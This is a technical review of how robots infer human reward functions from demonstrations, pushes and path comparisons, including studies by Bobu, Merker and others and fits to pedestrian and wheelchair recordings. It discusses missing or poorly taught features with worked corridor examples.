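A person who chooses sensibly can still mislead the robot if they didn't notice one of the options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who sees only the expensive peanuts in the flashy packet. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheap ones will infer that the shopper likes flashy packets.

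They simulated this in four grids of 20 by 20 cells, with weights for crossing lava, for reaching the goal (fixed at 2) and for each step. The simulated person took the best path from one set of paths, while the robot assumed a different set. The loss is the true reward the robot missed compared with a robot that knew the right set, so a negative loss means that the mistake happened to help. Each row summarises 24 runs:

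| Best path available to the person? | Set the robot assumed | Mean loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Overlaps the person's set | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| No | The person's set plus other paths | 0.228 | 1.64 |
| No | Overlaps the person's set | 2.059 | 24.73 |

The median loss was zero in every case, so the robot's mistake often had no effect on its behavior. The large losses occurred when the person's choice was the worst path in the robot's set. A person with only bad options took the least bad one. The robot compared that choice with better paths the person never had, and inferred that people like lava and long paths.

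Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that a person considered too many alternatives rather than too few, but their experiment with goals is an exception. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had also considered one that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. That extra path led to a loss of 0.666, a third of the value of reaching the goal.

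The three-path example is even more sensitive. We can add a path D, on which the person stays at the first door, with no length and no time near the nurse. None of the ten walkers considered it, since they all had somewhere to be. Refitting the two weights with D included gives about 0.18 per metre of length and 0.18 per metre near the nurse. Both weights are now positive, as if people enjoyed long walks and being close to the nurse, because the model has no other way to make staying at the door unlikely using only these two features. The average feature counts still match the recordings exactly. But the fitted model gives path B a probability of 29 percent, while 70 percent of people took it, so comparing the predicted paths with the real ones would reveal the mistake.

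An arrival bonus solves the problem because it raises the rewards of A, B and C equally relative to D. As the bonus grows, the probability of D falls towards zero and the other two weights return to −1.71 and −1.48. Any sufficiently large bonus works, but the recordings can't determine its exact size because nobody in them stayed behind.

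## Controlled experiments with missing or poorly taught features

In a made-up example, visitors to a hospital can reach a ward by two corridors of equal length. One is sunlit but has a queue outside the pharmacy, and the other is dark and empty. Visitors like sunlight, with a weight of +1, and dislike squeezing through a queue, with a weight of −2. The sunlit corridor then has a reward of −1 and the dark one 0. Under the maximum-entropy model, 27 percent of visitors take the sunlit corridor (e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹)).

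The robot has a feature for sunlight but none for queues. While there is a queue at the pharmacy, 27 percent of visitors take the sunlit corridor, and the only weight on sunlight that reproduces this is ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1. This weight has the wrong sign, because it implies that people avoid daylight, but the robot's predictions are perfect as long as the queue is there. When the pharmacy closes, 73 percent of visitors take the sunlit corridor. The robot still predicts 27 percent, and if it guides visitors, it will lead them down the dark corridor.

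The size of the error depends on how closely the missing feature varies with the known one:

| Where the queue is | Visitors who take the sunlit corridor | Fitted weight on sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the sunlit corridor | 27% | −1 |
| In the sunlit corridor half the time, otherwise nowhere | 50% | 0 |
| Half the time in each corridor | 61% | 0.45 |
| Nowhere | 73% | 1 |

For small weights, the fitted weight is approximately

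ŵ₁ ≈ w₁ + w₂ Cov(φ₁, φ₂) / Var(φ₁)

where φ₁ is the known feature, φ₂ is the missing one, and the covariance and variance describe how the features differ among the available options. The ratio is 1 in the first row, 0.5 in the second and 0 in the last two. The formula would therefore give a weight of 1 in the third row. The actual figure is lower because −2 is not a small weight. The queue pushes people now one way and now the other, so they seem to choose more erratically than they do, and the fit attributes this to a weaker interest in sunlight.

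Researchers need to know the true weights to measure such errors, so most of the experiments use a robot arm whose features they choose, and they tell people what to teach it. The arm carries a cup past a laptop and a person.

### Lowering confidence when no weights fit

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot estimate how well any of its possible rewards explains what a person does. They used α, the measure of how consistently people choose, for this purpose. If the features are right, a person's behaviour should look nearly optimal for some set of weights. If an important feature is missing, it may look erratic for all of them. (The paper writes β for α and uses costs, so its weights have the opposite sign.)

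For demonstrations, the method works as follows:

1. List candidate weights, all of length 1, and candidate values of α. The experiments used 19 sets of weights and nine values of α from 0.01 to 100. The length has to be fixed because behaviour reveals only the product of the weights and α.
2. Give every combination the same probability.
3. For each demonstration, multiply each combination's probability by how likely that combination makes the demonstrated path, compared with 1,500 alternative paths. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add to 1.
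4. If the most probable α is below a threshold for every set of weights, conclude that the features cannot explain the demonstration.

The robot can then stop and ask for help, or carry on as before. When α is close to zero, all weights make the demonstration about equally likely, so the robot learns almost nothing from it.

In an experiment by Bobu and colleagues, twelve people guided a real robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficient motion, height above the table and closeness to a laptop. When people were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. When they were asked to keep it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot had low confidence in every set of weights.

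But this depended on where the person was. When the person started in a different position, some of the paths that avoided them also stayed well away from the laptop. Given one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took the shortest way around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations produced low confidence. With all 12 combined, confidence remained low, though avoiding the laptop was slightly more likely than the other explanations.

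The two corridors show why. Sunlight is the only feature, so the size of its fitted weight is the robot's estimate of α. The estimates of 0 in the second row of the table and 0.45 in the third are low enough to be a warning. In the first row, where the error is largest, the estimate is 1, the same as for people who really do dislike sunlight. The method therefore gives no warning when a known feature fully accounts for the effect of the missing one. The best protection against this is to use demonstrations from more varied situations.

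Low confidence can also have causes other than a missing feature. The robot had a feature for height above the table, but this feature summed height along the whole path, so the best path dropped straight to the table and then slid along it. Most people instead lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration didn't clearly identify the right weights, although all 12 together did. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

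#### Interpreting a push

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. The robot then has to respond almost immediately, so Bobu and colleagues use a faster calculation:

1. Bend the planned path in the direction of the push, to estimate the path the person wanted.
2. Compute the feature counts of the bent path.
3. Find the smallest push, u\*, that would have produced the same counts.
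4. Compare it with the actual push, u:

α̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is how much people mind the effort. Confidence falls as a push wastes more effort, judged by the known features.

Suppose the robot knows only one feature, height above the table, which sideways force doesn't affect. Someone who pushes with 10 units of force downwards and 1 sideways wastes 1² = 1. Someone who wants to turn the cup upright and pushes with 1 unit downwards and 10 sideways wastes 10² = 100, so the robot's confidence is 100 times lower.

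The robot converts α̂ into a probability p that its features explain the push, using a model fitted to earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then changes its weights by

w ← w + ηp [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

where Φ stands for the feature counts and η is the size of the step. At p = 1, the robot learns from the push in full, as earlier methods always did. At p = 0, it ignores the push.

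In a study with 12 people, Bobu and colleagues compared this cautious robot with one that always learned fully from corrections. The arm carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and people tried to correct it. When the relevant feature was missing, the cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour. When the feature was present, the two robots performed about equally well. People also reported less unwanted learning with the cautious robot, but they did not rate it better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, since ignoring a puzzling push keeps the robot from learning something wrong but doesn't teach it to hold the cup upright.

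### Teaching the missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, added a way to teach the robot a missing feature. When confidence falls below the threshold, the robot asks the person for *feature traces*. For each trace, the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is absent. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they start with the cup above the laptop and move it outwards, then repeat in other directions and from other heights.

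A neural network learns to compute the feature from these traces. For any two states s and s′ on the same trace, with s coming first, training raises the probability

P(φ(s) > φ(s′)) = exp φ(s) / [exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)]

It also pulls the starting points of all traces towards one shared value and the end points towards another. Nobody has to assign the feature a numerical value, and a single trace of 39 states gives 741 ordered pairs to learn from. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the push that started the process to update that weight.

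Bobu and colleagues taught a robot arm six features in this way, including two that a social robot might need. One was a personal space that reaches farther in front of a person than to the side, which the network learned well from 10 traces. The other penalised passing over either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, between them, much as a social robot might be penalised for passing between two people who are talking. The network learned the general shape of this feature but not the details.

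They then removed one feature at a time from the robot's list and compared their feature-trace method with deep IRL, which learned from demonstrations of the whole task. Deep IRL received more recorded states, but the feature-trace method learned rewards closer to the true reward in all three tasks.

These traces came from experts. Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, dragging the arm with a mouse because of the pandemic. Their features were less accurate than the experts', but the accuracy was much closer to the experts' than to an untrained network's. With one of these features added, the robot learned a better reward than deep IRL did from expert demonstrations on the physical arm. However, experts supplied the corrections that set the weights, so although the study shows that novices can teach a feature, it doesn't show that they can teach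 how much the feature should count.

The results were weaker when people had to build the whole reward. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) started the robot with no features, taught it up to three, and then estimated their weights from one to three demonstrations by maximum-entropy IRL. With expert-taught features, this method outperformed deep IRL when the reward had two or three features, but with novice-taught features it had no reliable advantage. The comparison was tilted towards deep IRL, which again had expert data from the physical arm, but the result also suggests that the errors in several roughly taught features add up.

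The method assumes that a person who pushes a robot can tell which feature is missing. Neither study tested this, because the researchers told participants which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues add that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

A feature trace can mislead the robot in the same way as a demonstration. The network received the positions of the arm's joints and of nearby objects, and training became surprisingly difficult when it also received the hand's rotation. Some of these quantities happened to vary together in the traces. If someone always tilts the cup while moving it away from the laptop, the traces don't show whether the feature is distance or tilt.

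#### Rewards without a list of features

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a method that doesn't need a predefined list of features. A group of neural networks computes the reward from the positions of the robot and nearby objects. The software makes slightly altered copies of a person's path and trains the networks to give the original a higher reward than the copies. The same networks can learn from corrections and from people's rankings of several paths. In simulations and a user study, robots using this method learned tasks more accurately than robots using the comparison methods, particularly when the tasks were new or unexpected.

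A reward of this kind can include a preference that no designer thought of, but only if the robot's input contains the relevant information. A network that never receives the queue's position can't account for it any more than a weighted sum without a queue feature can. If the network receives the position but the queue is in the sunlit corridor in every recording, the data can't show whether people are avoiding the queue or the sunlight, so the weight of each remains undetermined.

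### Listed features that people taught poorly

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) build on these studies but address a different problem. They point out that language models can now extract a list of relevant features from a task description. A long list makes it less likely that a feature is missing altogether, but people can only pay attention to so much at once. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may not pay attention to how far it passes from the laptop.

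Their model of the demonstrator has a separate α for each feature:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σᵢ αᵢwᵢφᵢ(path))

Here αᵢ measures how much the person attended to feature i. Demonstrations reveal only the product αᵢwᵢ, so a product near zero could mean that the person doesn't care about the feature or wasn't attending to it.

#### Detecting neglect from variation

The detection rule assumes that people keep a feature fairly constant when they attend to it:

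1. Compute the variance of each feature count across the demonstrations.
2. Simulate demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore the rest, covering every possible combination. Record how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they don't.
3. For every set of features the person might have neglected, compute how likely the observed variances are.
4. Give more weight to sets of features that matter for the task, as judged by a language model, and choose the most probable set.

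Suppose that in simulation, a demonstrator's distance from a person has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres if the demonstrator attends to it and 20 if not. Ten real demonstrations have a standard deviation of 10. If the distances follow a normal distribution, this result is about 80 times as likely from a demonstrator who ignored the distance as from one who attended to it. The simulation is necessary because 10 centimetres may be a lot of variation for one feature and very little for another.

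Irrelevant features also vary a lot, and the language model's judgment keeps the robot from asking about them. Excluding these features reduces computation too, because the number of possible feature sets grows from 16 with four features to 256 with eight.

For a robot in a corridor, variation is a less reliable sign of inattention. A person who leaves a metre of clearance in a lobby and half a metre in a narrow passage may be paying close attention both times. The rule can also mistake a lack of variation for attention. In recordings from an empty corridor, closeness to others is always zero. The rule would count this as careful attention if the simulated demonstrators had walked among people. If they had also walked in an empty corridor, the variance would be uninformative, leaving only the language model's judgment.

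#### Asking for another demonstration

After identifying a neglected feature, the robot names it, for instance by saying that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop. It then asks for more demonstrations that focus on that feature.

When the robot estimates the weights, it assumes that the person paid close attention to the named feature and little to the others in the new demonstrations. It assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations. A person who concentrates on the laptop may let the cup tilt, and if the robot treated every aspect of the new demonstration as equally deliberate, it would give tilting too little weight.

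Merker and colleagues first tested this with simulated teachers, who gave 10 demonstrations while ignoring one or two of four features, and then up to five more on request. The robot recovered a better reward when it asked about the features it had identified than when it asked about random ones. It did so whichever single feature the teacher had ignored, but the gain varied when the teacher had ignored two. When the ignored feature was height above the table, the robot did well even before asking, because paths that were good on the other features tended to stay low.

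Twelve people then taught a real arm, with three demonstrations for each of two neglected features. Before each request, the robot gave no guidance, showed how it would currently do the task, or named the feature. The reward scores are on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst to the best test path:

| Before asking, the robot | Change in reward score | Workload, out of 100 | People who liked this best |
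|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only approach that improved the reward on average. The difference was statistically significant but small, about 4 percent of the range. Differences in workload and preference were not significant.

The improvement also depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. When it treated them like any others, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017, no better than giving no guidance. When Merker and colleagues assumed that people were attending to the neglected feature in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. So naming a feature may help mainly because the robot no longer has to guess what the person was concentrating on.

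When the robot named a feature, participants became less consistent about the others, as one would expect if they had shifted their attention. But they disagreed about what the request meant. Some thought they should show a safe working distance from the laptop and moved closer to it than before, while others kept as far away as they could. For distance to the person, the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with it. If a robot pooled demonstrations from several people, its detection rule might well flag the feature they had just been trying to teach.

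In this study, the robot always named the correct feature, so it tested the request but not the detection rule.

### Asking people to compare two paths

A person who struggled to demonstrate something the first time may struggle again. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot show two paths and ask which is better. It chooses the questions as follows:

1. Sort the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant, using the variance rule and a language model.
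2. Estimate a probability distribution over the weights from the demonstrations, and approximate it with a Gaussian.
3. Keep this distribution for the well-taught features. For the poorly taught ones, discard what the demonstrations suggested and treat all weights as equally plausible. For the irrelevant ones, concentrate the distribution near zero.
4. Consider many pairs of paths and pick the one whose answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the weights the most.
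5. Update the distribution with the answer and return to step 4.

The third step is the main innovation. Standard methods start from the demonstrations as they are, so they use their first questions to correct errors about features the person neglected.

#### What makes a question informative

The nurse in the corridor can illustrate the fourth step. Suppose the robot knows that each metre of length has a weight of −1, but thinks the weight per metre near the nurse is equally likely to be 0 or −3. It could ask three questions:

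| Question | People who choose the second path, if the weight is 0 | The same, if the weight is −3 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m or 10 m, both clear of the nurse | 73% | 73% | 0 bits |
| 10 m with 1 m near the nurse, or 10 m clear | 50% | 95% | 0.21 bits |
| 10 m with 1 m near the nurse, or 11 m clear | 27% | 88% | 0.30 bits |

The first question is useless because the answer doesn't depend on the unknown weight. The third is better than the second, even though the second isolates the feature the robot is unsure about. If people don't mind being near the nurse, the second question gives them no reason to prefer either path, so they choose at random. The third gives them a reason to choose the shorter path, so their answer is more revealing.

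Merker and colleagues also tested adding an explanation that names the poorly taught feature and asks the person to focus on it. The robot then assumes that the answer depends on that feature alone. This makes answers easier to interpret but removes information about trade-offs. Someone who ignores length when answering the third question can show that closeness to the nurse is bad, but not whether avoiding it is worth a one-metre detour.

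#### Results with simulated and real people

In simulation, the robot carried either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the new starting distribution gave a reward score 13.0 percent higher than the standard method after five questions, and 11.3 percent higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 percent after four questions, came when the simulated teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

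When the robot wrongly classified a well-taught feature as poorly taught in the first step, it discarded good information and had to ask for it again. Explanations helped at first, but when only one feature was neglected, performance began to decline after a few questions. The robot kept learning about the named feature without learning how to balance it against the others.

Twelve people then each answered 10 questions for each of two neglected features, under four conditions: with the standard or the new starting distribution, and with or without an explanation. The new distribution and the explanation each improved the reward significantly, by about the same amount, and combining them worked best. Explanations also reduced reported workload from about 25 to about 17 out of 100 and made the questions easier to answer. But people didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations,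 and one said they liked balancing the features themselves.

Explanations helped people over ten questions despite the decline seen in simulation, possibly because simulated teachers without an explanation weighed all the features correctly in every answer. Real people probably can't do that.

A simulated teacher, rather than the participants, supplied the demonstrations, and Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore tested whether people can teach features already known to be neglected, but not whether the robot can identify the features a real person neglects.

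They also ran some of the learned paths on a real robot arm that carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected distance to the cat, the standard method still moved the knife much closer to the cat than the new method did, even after ten questions. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, the methods looked similar, because blade direction varied so widely among the available paths that even randomly chosen questions often revealed what people wanted.

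### Which methods address which failure

A feature that is absent from the list and a listed feature that people taught poorly can lead to the same bad behaviour, but they need different remedies:

| Method | Feature absent from the list | Listed feature, poorly taught | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence estimate | Detects it, unless known features explain the same behaviour | Not designed for this | Demonstrate or correct as usual |
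| Feature traces | Adds it to the list | Not designed for this | Recognise what is missing and teach it |
| Neural reward without a list | Can learn it if the robot's input contains it | Can learn it from suitable corrections or rankings | Demonstrate, correct or rank |
| Requests for targeted demonstrations | Does not detect it | Detects it from variation | Repeat the task with a different focus |
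| Targeted comparisons | Does not detect it | Chooses questions about it | Choose between two paths |

The two 2026 methods would not correct the robot's mistake about sunlight. If 27 percent of visitors take the sunlit corridor, the sunlight feature varies as much as it would if 73 percent did. Under the variance rule, sunlight would therefore count as just as well taught as it would have been without the queue, and the robot would have no reason to ask about it. The weight of −1 would then carry over into the starting distribution for its questions.

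Comparing paths might expose the error by accident if the robot happened to show people a sunlit corridor without a queue. But the robot would be unlikely to choose that comparison, because its confidence about sunlight would already be fairly high. A sensible system would estimate confidence continuously and also ask targeted questions about the features already on its list. None of these experiments tested that combination.

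### Can people supply the missing information?

One objection to all this is that it makes people do the designer's work. The evidence on effort is fairly reassuring for comparisons. Merker and colleagues compared the people in their explanation conditions with those who had given demonstrations after an explanation in the earlier study. Physical demand was 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, but that difference was not significant, and without physical demand the scores were nearly equal. Choosing between paths seems to save people's arms more than their attention. (These were separate groups of 12, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

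A more serious objection is that people may not be able to name what matters. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, participants had heard all four objectives before they started, but they often misjudged which feature the robot had got wrong when it only showed them what it had learned. If the robot names the feature, people don't have to work this out, but it can only name features on its list. When a feature is missing from the list, people have to identify it themselves, with less help than these participants had.

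The language model doesn't fully solve this either. Its instructions are to count a feature as relevant only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to leave it out when in doubt. This works for spilled coffee and hot stoves, but many social norms are subtler. A robot that rolls between two people talking harms nobody, so a language model might reasonably judge the feature irrelevant, and the robot would then never ask about it.

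### From a tabletop to a corridor

Nearly all of this evidence comes from robot arms carrying objects past things that don't move, and much of it comes from simulated teachers who choose exactly as the robot assumes. None of these experiments involved a robot moving through a crowd, where the true weights are unknown and people respond to what the robot does.

The person teaching a robot arm is usually also the person who wants the task done. In a hospital corridor, the robot's operator might be willing to answer ten questions, but the robot also affects other people, such as the nurse who has to step aside. Pedestrians can't easily push a delivery robot onto a better path, and most won't stop to explain what bothered them.

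Questions about bad behaviour are also hard to ask safely. Merker and colleagues showed participants animated paths because running arbitrary paths on a real robot arm would be dangerous. A safety filter would remove the dangerous paths, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour. The researchers cite work suggesting that rewards learned from such data are too high for behaviour people reject. A hospital could show its staff animations of a robot passing at various distances, but a robot on a screen may feel quite different from one rolling towards them.

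## Studies that fit weights to recorded human movement

Since nobody knows pedestrians' true reward, researchers fit a reward to some of the recordings and test how well it predicts the rest. *Where Do You Go?* (2025) describes the standard procedure for the ETH and UCY recordings, in which researchers train the software on four of the five scenes and test it on the fifth. The software receives 3.2 seconds of a person's path and predicts the next 4.8 seconds.

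The usual score is the *average displacement error*, the mean distance between the predicted and recorded positions. The *final displacement error* uses only the last position. If a method chooses among candidate paths, researchers can also score it by the probability it assigned to the path the person took.

A good score means different things depending on which recordings the researchers held back for testing. Testing on new people in the same corridor shows whether the weights carry over from one person to another, but not whether they would work in another building. Good predictions also don't prove that the weights are right. In the two-corridor hospital example, the robot predicted the visitors' choices perfectly with a weight that implied they disliked sunlight.

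### Ten pairs of drivers side by side

Morales and Ferreri knew where everyone in their study was going, which is an advantage over most recordings of pedestrians. Ten pairs of people drove powered chairs around a loop of office corridors between 2.24 and 2.60 metres wide, with cones in the way in about half the runs. The partners knew each other and had the same seniority, since differences in status can affect how close people stay to each other. Morales and Ferreri showed them the route and asked them to drive side by side while talking. The 85 recordings last 409 minutes in total.

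The reward penalises departures from preferred values, as described earlier, with progress as the only term for which more is always better. These are the features and the weights that the finished planner uses:

| Feature | Preferred value | Weight in the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing to the partner | Nearly abreast | 0.53 |
| Distance to the partner | About 1.4 m, varying near obstacles | 2.00 |
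| Speed | Depends on how sharply the path curves | 3.00 |
| Acceleration | Zero | 1.05 |
| Distance from the vehicle's own lane | Zero | 1.91 |
| Position across the corridor | The vehicle's own lane | 6.00 |
| Heading | Along the lane | 3.00 |
| Progress | More is better | 0.95 |

Each weight applies to a scaled feature. The scale is 0.3 metres for the distance to the partner and 0.2 metres per second for speed. With the weights applied, being 0.3 metres too far from the partner is as bad as driving about 0.13 metres per second too slowly.

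#### Fitting the weights

Each demonstration is a single moment in a recording. From the vehicle's position and speed at that moment, the planner generates candidate motions for the next 3 seconds. The candidate closest to what the driver did counts as the driver's choice. The fit then finds the non-negative weights that make these choices most probable under the maximum-entropy model, with a small L2 penalty.

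Morales and Ferreri used 900 samples and took a quarter of them from moments when the vehicle was moving slower than 0.6 metres per second. The drivers were nearly always cruising, and without slow moments the data would have contained no evidence about standing still.

The distance and bearing to the partner come from the partner's recorded motion over the 3 seconds, which keeps errors in predicting that motion out of the weights. But the drivers didn't know how the partner would move, so when a driver misjudged what the partner was about to do, the fitted weights reflected the driver's resulting movement as if it were a preference.

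To test the weights, Morales and Ferreri refitted the model ten times, leaving out a different pair each time:

| Weights | Mean log-likelihood | Typical probability of the driver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | −4.774 | 0.8% |
| All equal | −3.786 | 2.3% |
| Fitted to all ten pairs | −3.346 | 3.5% |
| Fitted without the pair being tested | −3.360 | 3.5% |

The probabilities in the last column are the exponentials of the log-likelihoods. The chance figure corresponds to a random choice among about 118 candidates. On average, the choices of a held-out pair had a normalised rank of 0.898, where 1 is the best candidate and 0.5 is chance, so about a tenth of the candidates scored higher. Ranks for individual pairs were between 0.848 and 0.934.

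The weights carry over to new drivers, since leaving a pair out of the fit barely changed the log-likelihood. But equal weights achieve about two thirds of the improvement over chance, so most of the predictive power comes from the choice of features, their scales and their preferred values, which inverse reinforcement learning did not estimate. Some of the remaining third may come from the overall size of the weights, which describes how consistently people choose, rather than from the trade-offs between features.

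A high rank also doesn't mean the planner can predict where a vehicle will go. In a separate test on 300 recorded moments, Morales and Ferreri compared the end of the planner's chosen motion with the driver's actual position 3 seconds later. The mean distance was 1.65 metres, versus 2.01 metres for a random choice. A planner that ignored the partner did worse than chance, at 2.30 metres.

The closest candidate ended 1.06 metres away on average, although the median was 0.26 metres, so at some moments no candidate resembled what the driver did. The candidates are simple arcs, which cannot represent slowing down and then moving in behind the partner. If the same happened during fitting, the software would have learned from a choice that the driver never made.

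#### Why the planner uses different weights

Morales and Ferreri changed several of the fitted weights to deal with problems that build up over a whole run, such as the vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. The fit cannot detect these problems because it ranks motions one moment at a time. They list only the weights that the planner uses. The weight of 6.00 for position across the corridor may therefore reflect what kept the simulated vehicles in order more than what the drivers cared about.

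The weight on progress would need careful interpretation even if it came straight from the fit, because in any short window it partly represents the value of having less of the route left to drive.

With the adjusted weights, the planner kept simulated vehicles in conversational formation more of the time than human drivers did. Morales and Ferreri counted a pair as in formation when the partner was within 25 degrees of abreast and less than 2 metres away. In the clear corridor, the simulated vehicles were in formation 81 percent of the time in one direction and 92 percent in the other, compared with 53 and 56 percent for the human drivers. Among the cones, the figures were 61 and 69 percent for the planner and 34 and 36 percent for the drivers. No vehicle touched a wall or a cone, although the separate braking rules were a large part of the reason.

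#### One preferred distance for two formations

The planner drove differently from the people it learned from, who alternated between two formations. In one, the drivers rode on a close diagonal, typically 0.65 metres apart across the corridor and 0.68 metres along it. In the other, they rode abreast, 1.41 metres apart. Each pair spent 38 to 60 percent of the time in the close formation, and they usually switched after a few seconds.

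A penalty of the form −w|f − f\*| is highest at one value, f\*. The simulated vehicles therefore settled at a lateral separation of about 1.16 metres, a value between those of the two human formations. A larger weight would only hold them closer to this compromise. In the clear corridor, the standard deviation of their separation was 0.16 metres, compared with about 0.45 metres for the drivers.

Two preferred distances would solve only part of the problem, because a planner that always takes the best option would stay in whichever formation scored higher. It would also need a reason to switch, and the recordings don't provide one, because position along the route explains less than a tenth of the variation between formations. Morales and Ferreri accept the difference because people could converse properly for only 29 percent of their time in the close formation, compared with 56 percent in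 the wide one. That is reasonable for a vehicle meant to help people talk, but it makes the preferred distance partly a design decision.

#### A speed limit that looks like a preference

The vehicles could not go faster than 1.24 metres per second, and the drivers' speeds cluster at exactly that value. The limit censored their preferences in the statistical sense, since someone who wanted to drive at 1.3 metres per second and someone who wanted to drive at 2 would both have been recorded at 1.24.

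Morales and Ferreri fitted the preferred speed on straight stretches to the drivers' median speeds and got 1.09 metres per second. They thought the speed limit had made this figure too low, so they used 1.24 instead. The limit may not be the whole explanation, since capping the highest speeds does not change a median below the cap. Drivers may also have slowed down for each other. A robot with a higher top speed would need new recordings, because these cannot show how fast the drivers would have liked to go.

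The limit on the vehicle's speed could also distort the weights. If the candidates had included speeds the vehicle couldn't reach, the fit would have treated every failure to go faster as a choice to go slower.

### Guessing where pedestrians were going

On a public pavement, researchers usually have to guess where people are going. The survey *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes a maximum-entropy method that gives every possible destination a probability based on where earlier pedestrians went. If there are no earlier paths, the method uses objects in the scene, such as doors and chairs.

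*Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (2020) learns two rewards, one for passing through a place and one for ending a path there. Likely endpoints include building entrances, parked cars and the points where a pavement leaves the scene. The policy spreads its predictions over several possible goals, so the fit doesn't depend on guessing a single goal correctly.

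A simpler solution is to treat the last point of each recorded path as the goal. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Integrated decision-control for social robot autonomous navigation considering nonlinear dynamics model*, using recordings from the ZARA scenes, which give each pedestrian's position every 0.4 seconds. They acknowledge that the real destinations are unknown, but argue that endpoints are reasonable goals within a limited training area, much like the preset waypoints of a self-driving car.

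The last recorded point of a person's path works well enough as a goal for a simulated robot. It is less reliable for inferring what people want, because it is often only the place where someone left the camera's view. Suppose a woman is walking to a bus stop straight ahead, beyond the edge of the picture. A group is standing near that edge, so she heads slightly left from the start to pass them with a metre to spare. Her path to the last recorded point is straight. If the fit takes that point as her goal, she appears to have made no detour, so her path provides no evidence that she minded passing close to the group.

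Treating each path's endpoint as the person's goal also means that everyone in the recordings is assumed to have reached their goal. Someone who gave up because of a crowd and turned towards a side street is treated as having wanted to go to the side street. An easy check would be to refit the reward using only paths that end at a door or another plausible destination, and see whether it changes.

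Li and colleagues also wrongly attribute the ZARA scenes to the ETH dataset. *Where Do You Go?* lists two scenes under ETH (ETH and HOTEL) and three under UCY (UNIV, ZARA1 and ZARA2). The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) credits Zara to UCY too. The mistake doesn't affect the results, but anyone repeating the study with the ETH dataset would be using different recordings.

### A learned reward inside a hand-set sum

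Li and colleagues used deep IRL to learn a social reward from these paths. Their state describes the robot's position relative to its goal, the boundaries of the area, and the positions and velocities of the four nearest pedestrians. They then added the learned reward to several terms of their own:

R = c₁R_goal + c₂R_obstacle + c₃R_close + c₄R_arrival + c₅R_social

- R_goal is the part of the robot's driving force that points towards the goal. It is negative when the robot pushes away from the goal.
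- R_obstacle rewards the robot for braking as it approaches an obstacle or a person, and penalises it for accelerating.
- R_close is 1 within 0.5 metres of somebody, 0.5 within 1.2 metres and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues call it a penalty, so c₃ has to be negative.
- R_arrival is 1 within 0.1 metres of the goal and 0 otherwise.
- R_social is the output of the neural network.

Li and colleagues set the constants c₁ to c₅ by hand and do not give their values. The robot's trade-off between reaching its goal and following the pedestrians' example therefore depends on constants that were not learned from pedestrian data. The learned reward can also depend on the goal and on the distance to people, which other terms already cover, so the sum may count both more than once.

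Li and colleagues included R_goal and R_obstacle because a robot with realistic mass and wheels takes time to change its velocity, which makes it hard for the software to connect an action with its reward. The two terms reward the right push immediately, before the robot's speed has changed much. Training became much less stable when the researchers removed them.

That was their only test of removing part of the reward. They never trained the same robot with c₅ set to zero, as Guo and colleagues did with the social term in *SocialNav*. The robot might perform just as well without the learned reward, since the other terms already direct it toward a goal and away from people.

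The main comparison doesn't settle this either. Li and colleagues compared their robot with a simplified one that also used the learned reward but could change its velocity instantly. Among 15 simulated pedestrians, their robot completed 91 percent of its runs and hit a person in 7 percent, while the simplified robot completed 94 percent and hit a person in 4 percent. Their robot's peak acceleration was only 8.3 percent of the simplified robot's, which benefits anyone standing nearby. But both robots had the learned reward, so the benefit comes from other differences, such as the model of how wheel forces move the robot and the force terms in the reward.

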